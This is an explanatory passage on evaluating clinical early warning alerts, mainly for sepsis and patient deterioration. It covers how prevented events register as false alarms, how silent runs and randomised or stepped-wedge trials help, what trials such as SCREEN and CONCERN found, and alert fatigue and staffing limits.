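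The calendar models succeed partly because their alerts cover so much of the season. The events all began within a stretch of about 110 days, from 22 April to 8 August, and most began between May and July. The onset models didn't raise alerts on days marked as risk days, and the records mark 60 of these in 2023. If most of them fell within the stretch, only 50 or 60 days were left for alerts. The neural networks alerted on about 50 days that year, so they may have done little more than alert throughout the season whenever no event was under way.

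The metrics also improved together when the decision trees used less past data. With weather and calendar data combined, shortening the history from 30 days to 14 raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.871, F1 from 0.555 to 0.571 and the number of events caught from six to seven. The number of alert days hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from alerting more often.

The two ways of scoring led to different conclusions about how far ahead to predict. When Dimitrovski and colleagues changed the TCN's warning window from 3–7 days ahead to 5–10 days ahead, its AUROC fell from 0.880 to 0.808 and its F1 from 0.515 to 0.310, but the average number of events it caught rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.6. The new window covers six days instead of five, and the model alerted on 59 days instead of 52, so it had more chances to hit each event. The fall in AUROC and F1 is the better guide here because the extra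 alerts could easily explain the extra events caught.

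## When a warning changes the outcome it is scored against

In the vineyard, seizure and language-model studies, nobody acted on the alerts, because the researchers generated them from existing records. In live use, people do act on alerts, and their actions change the record used to score the system. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient recovers, the record shows an alert with no event after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

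### Prevented events count as false alarms

Suppose 150 patients in a hospital would deteriorate over a year if nobody received a warning. A system raises 200 alert episodes. Of these, 100 are true warnings, each for a different one of the 150 patients, and 100 are false alarms. Staff respond to the true warnings and prevent 40 events.

| | Nobody sees the alerts | Staff prevent 40 events | Staff prevent 100 events |
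|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the record | 150 | 110 | 50 |
| Events with a warning | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Alert episodes with no event | 100 | 140 | 200 |
| Precision | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Event recall | 67% | 55% | 0% |

The system raises the same alerts in all three columns, but its scores fall as it does more good. If P is the true precision, R the true event recall and q the share of warned events that staff prevent, then

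recorded precision = P × (1 − q)

recorded event recall = R × (1 − q) / (1 − R × q)

Measured lead time can shrink too, because early warnings are the easiest to act on. Suppose half of the 100 true warnings come six hours ahead and half come two hours ahead, an average of four hours. If staff prevent 35 of the events with six hours' notice and five of those with two, the 60 warned events left in the record have an average lead time of three hours.

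Retraining the system on this record carries the error into later versions, because 40 patients who were about to deteriorate are labelled as having no event.

Records from before a system went live have a milder form of the same problem, because staff were already preventing some events. In the surgical data that Zhao used, anaesthetists presumably treated some falls in blood pressure before they became episodes, and a model's warnings of those falls would count as false alarms. Zhao notes that replaying alerts on past records does not estimate what would have happened if patients had been treated differently.

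Earthquake alerts don't change the outcome they are scored against, because no alert can stop the ground from shaking. Mousavi and colleagues could therefore count hits and misses even after sending live warnings to millions of people. But those counts don't show whether the alerts prevented any injuries, which the researchers say is hard to measure.

### When suspicion or an alert creates the event

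Other effects make a live system look better than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order enters the patient's record, and a model that reads the record raises its score. The alert may come before the recorded onset, but the doctor already suspects sepsis. The Epic model's AUROC fell steeply when Kamran and colleagues left out scores produced after such orders, and the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that the model had learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology".

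Learning from staff isn't always a fault, and CONCERN, a warning system for hospital wards, does it by design. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, its hourly risk scores draw on how often and when nurses assess each patient, since nurses watch a patient more closely when they are worried. An alert based on a nurse's worry can still be news to the doctor. Its value depends on whether the person who receives it already knew, which is rarely clear from the patient's record.

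An alert can also create the event it predicts. Chan and colleagues used a common definition of sepsis that requires both signs of organ failure and a blood culture or antibiotic order. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may meet the definition, and the false alarm would be counted as a hit.

Alerts change what doctors order. SCREEN, a 2025 trial in five Saudi hospitals that Critical Care Reviews summarises, ran the same sepsis alert on all wards but hid it from staff on some. On wards where staff saw the alert, 60% of the patients who triggered it had a blood culture during their stay, compared with 50% on wards where it was hidden. For new antibiotics, the figures were 81% and 72%. The two groups weren't perfectly matched, since 15% of patients triggered the alert on wards where staff saw it and 18% on wards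 where they didn't.

The two distortions can cancel each other out. Suppose staff again prevent 40 events, but 40 of the 100 false alarms lead to orders that cause the patient to be recorded as a case. The record then contains 150 events, 100 of them with a warning, and 100 alerts with no event. Precision is 50% and event recall is 67%, the same as if nobody had seen the alerts.

### Ways to recover the missing events

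The simplest remedy is to run the system silently before launch, so that it produces alerts nobody sees. The alerts then can't distort the score by leading staff to prevent events or label them. The score carries over to the live system only if patients and care stay much the same after launch. A silent run also doesn't correct for events that staff prevent or label because of their own suspicions.

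A silent period is only useful if the analyst scores it separately. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients*, studied VitalCare, a system that a South Korean hospital ran silently for three months before its launch. They report an AUROC of 0.865 for predicting death, resuscitation or an unplanned move to intensive care within six hours. That figure covers 32,720 admissions, only 5,375 of them from the silent period. For the other 84%, staff could see the scores, so successful prevention could have lowered the AUROC, and moves to intensive care that the scores prompted could have raised it. The silent period had about 370 unplanned moves and 106 deaths, enough for a useful separate estimate.

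Randomisation also measures how many events the alerts prevent. If the hospital in the example shows alerts on a random half of its wards, it can expect about 75 events on the wards with hidden alerts and 55 on the others, which means the alerts prevented about 20. The hidden alerts also provide undistorted precision and event recall. This assumes that the alerts on one ward don't affect care on another. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged 12% of the alerts in the hidden group, probably because some patients moved between wards. Such mixing makes the measured benefit smaller.

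Randomised trials also need many events. With 75 events in one arm and 55 in the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 42 (20 ± 1.96 × √130), even if events are independent. A year-long trial at one hospital could therefore fail to show a clear benefit from a system that prevents more than a quarter of events.

Hospitals that don't want to withhold alerts from half their wards permanently can introduce them in stages. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without alerts and switches to them at a randomly chosen date. A simple before-and-after comparison is much weaker because other changes at the same time can distort it, as Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*. A staggered trial can separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of such changes because some wards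 still lack alerts when the changes happen, but the analysis has to model trends over time correctly.

If randomisation is impossible, an analyst can compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be nearly identical except that one triggered an alert. The method fails if staff can see the score and also respond to patients just below the threshold. It also provides little evidence about patients with very high scores.

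Independent reviewers can try to identify prevented events case by case. They read each patient's record up to the moment of the alert, without knowing what staff did next, and judge whether the patient was deteriorating. If they correctly identify all 40 prevented events in the example, precision rises from 30% back to 50%. If they also accept 20 of the false alarms as justified, it rises to 60%, so the result depends on how well they can distinguish prevented events from false alarms. To correct event recall, they also have to review patients who had no alert.

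A last option is to define the outcome without reference to treatment, for example as death instead of a move to intensive care. An alert then can't create the event it is scored against by prompting a transfer, but an alert that helps prevent a death still counts as a false alarm. Outcomes based on laboratory results also depend on staff, because somebody has to order the test. In the VitalCare study, 98% of admissions in the comparison of baseline characteristics had no measurement of lactate, a common marker of severe illness.

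### Do patients do better?

Most studies do not test this. A review of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of its 11 studies measured the effects of using the alerts, rather than diagnostic accuracy alone.

One of those three was a 2022 study of TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, and it was the best-known evidence at the time. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment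 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

However, nobody randomised how quickly staff responded. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may have waited more than three hours because the team was overwhelmed, and an overwhelmed team could harm patients with or without TREWS. All the patients in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison measures the benefit of responding quickly to TREWS rather than the benefit of having it.

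SCREEN is stronger evidence because the researchers randomised when each ward's alerts became visible. An alert fired when a patient had two of three warning signs, in breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, within 12 hours. The trial covered 60,055 patients between 2019 and 2021.

| Outcome | Alerts hidden | Alerts visible | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
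| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

The first two ratios compare risks and the others compare odds. The crude death rates are nearly equal, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Adjustment is necessary because wards gained visible alerts as the Covid-19 pandemic went on, and 11.8% of patients in the visible group had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the hidden group. But the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic. The increase in *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, is a plausible side effect of treating more people.

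The trial of CONCERN, published in 2025, found a larger effect with a simpler design. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The result is remarkable for a system that mostly passes on what nurses have noticed, and a second trial in other hospitals would make it more convincing. Using only scores from before anyone was worried is a sensible way to test the Epic model, but it would remove much of the information that CONCERN depends on.

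Alerts that aren't based on ward scores can also help. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, tested alerts based on heart tracings and found lower mortality over 90 days.

Non-randomised studies mostly point the same way but are harder to interpret. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used regression discontinuity at one academic hospital. According to The Hospitalist's summary, the alerts and the teamwork around them reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide interval of 0.8 to 20.1, but did not reduce mortality.

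At 11 New Jersey hospitals, mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The alerts called the rapid response team automatically, and the team responded more often than before, according to Cheng (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. Because the hospitals changed both the warning and the response, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

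VitalCare's results show how much such comparisons depend on the chosen dates. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest fell by 25%, from an average of 10.57 per 1,000 patients in 2019–2022 to 7.93 in 2023. But VitalCare went live in March 2023, so the 2023 figure includes two months without it. Deaths fell from 19.7 per 1,000 admissions in the winter when the system ran silently to 16.8 the following winter, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.12). Some of the authors work for AITRICS, which developed the system.

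Some trials measure how quickly patients get treatment instead. In a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff there were already fast, so even a very early alert could not have saved much time. In another randomised study, with 598 emergency patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1, though the pharmacist may have contributed as much to these improvements as the warning did.

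### False alarms and the response to the next alert

A warning prevents harm only if people respond, and false alarms could make them less willing to. At one major US health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model's failures. In SCREEN, by contrast, nurses acknowledged 73% of the visible alerts and doctors 72%.

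The gap between 13% and 73% doesn't measure the effect of false alarms, because the hospitals, alerts and procedures all differed. SCREEN, for example, built the next steps for assessing a patient into the electronic record. Comparing busy and quiet shifts at one hospital wouldn't isolate that effect either, since a busy shift brings more alarms and also leaves less time for each.

Staff can also acknowledge an alert without acting on it. Within 12 hours of an alert in SCREEN, 14.2% of patients had a lactate test when staff could see the alert and 10.3% when they couldn't. For intravenous fluids, the figures were 14.4% and 6.8%. Staff may have checked many of the other patients and correctly decided to do nothing, so we can't tell from these figures how many true warnings they ignored.

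How much false alarms reduce people's response to warnings matters more than whether they reduce it at all. Suppose the US tornado service could raise its detection rate from about 60% to its goal of 72% by issuing more false alarms. If the share of people who take shelter when warned stays the same, a fifth more people will respond to a warning of a real tornado. The gain disappears only if that share falls by at least a sixth, for example from 60% to 50% (0.60 × 0.60 = 0.72 × 0.50). A smaller loss of trust would not by itself justify issuing fewer warnings. The loss is hard to estimate from casualty records, because places with many false alarms may also differ in their housing or in how many tornadoes strike at night.

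People may forgive some kinds of error more readily than others. In the survey after the 2025 earthquake near Istanbul, 92% of respondents called the alert useful, although 49.5% said it came during or after the shaking. So at least 41% found a late alert useful. But Mousavi and colleagues found that people who received the alert in time were more likely to say they would trust the next one. The respondents had all just experienced a real earthquake, so their answers are weak evidence about trust after a false alarm.

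### Alerts for a team of limited size

Even staff who trust every alert can run out of time. In the NewYork-Presbyterian simulation, where a physician assistant covers 200 patients and can check M of them per shift, Chan and colleagues also worked out how many patients the system should flag. An alert raises a patient's chance of joining the assistant's list from 10% to 60%, so the list just fills the available time when

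share of patients flagged = (M / 200 − 0.1) / 0.5

If M is 20 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, because requests from other staff already fill the list. Alerts still help because they put more sepsis patients on the list. With 20 checks and no alerts, the assistant would reach only about 10% of the sepsis patients. Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy is to flag the larger of two shares of patients, the share that fills the list or the share that gives the list the highest proportion of sepsis patients. For the Epic model, the second share is 8%.

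| Checks per shift | Best share of patients to flag, Epic model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 100 | 80% |

A fixed threshold can't suit all these staffing levels. One that always flags 20% of patients flags about 40, which is too many when only 10 checks are available and leaves 60 checks unused when 100 are. In the simulation, checks found up to 40% fewer sepsis cases with fixed thresholds that flagged 20% or 40% of patients than with the best threshold. When checks are scarce, a hospital would need about 67% more of them to make up a 40% loss (1 / 0.6 = 1.67). When the assistant saw the highest-scoring patients first, the loss from using fixed thresholds was still up to 50%.

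Chan and colleagues propose an "operational AUC" for choosing between models. It is the share of sepsis patients whom the assistant checks, using the best threshold at each staffing level, averaged across the levels a hospital expects. With 10 to 30 checks per shift, it was 0.39 for their decision trees and 0.34 for the Epic model, although the Epic model had the higher ordinary AUROC. To calculate it, a hospital has to estimate its own response rates, which it can't do from past scores and outcomes alone.

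The simulation assumes that staff respond to 60% of alerts, however many there are. This is least plausible in the last row of the table, where the system flags 160 of 200 patients in one shift. If the response rate fell as alerts became more common, the 80% in that row would be wrong. The outcomes come from hospitals that already used a simpler rule to trigger sepsis alerts, so some patients the simulation counts as false positives may have avoided sepsis because someone acted on one of those alerts.
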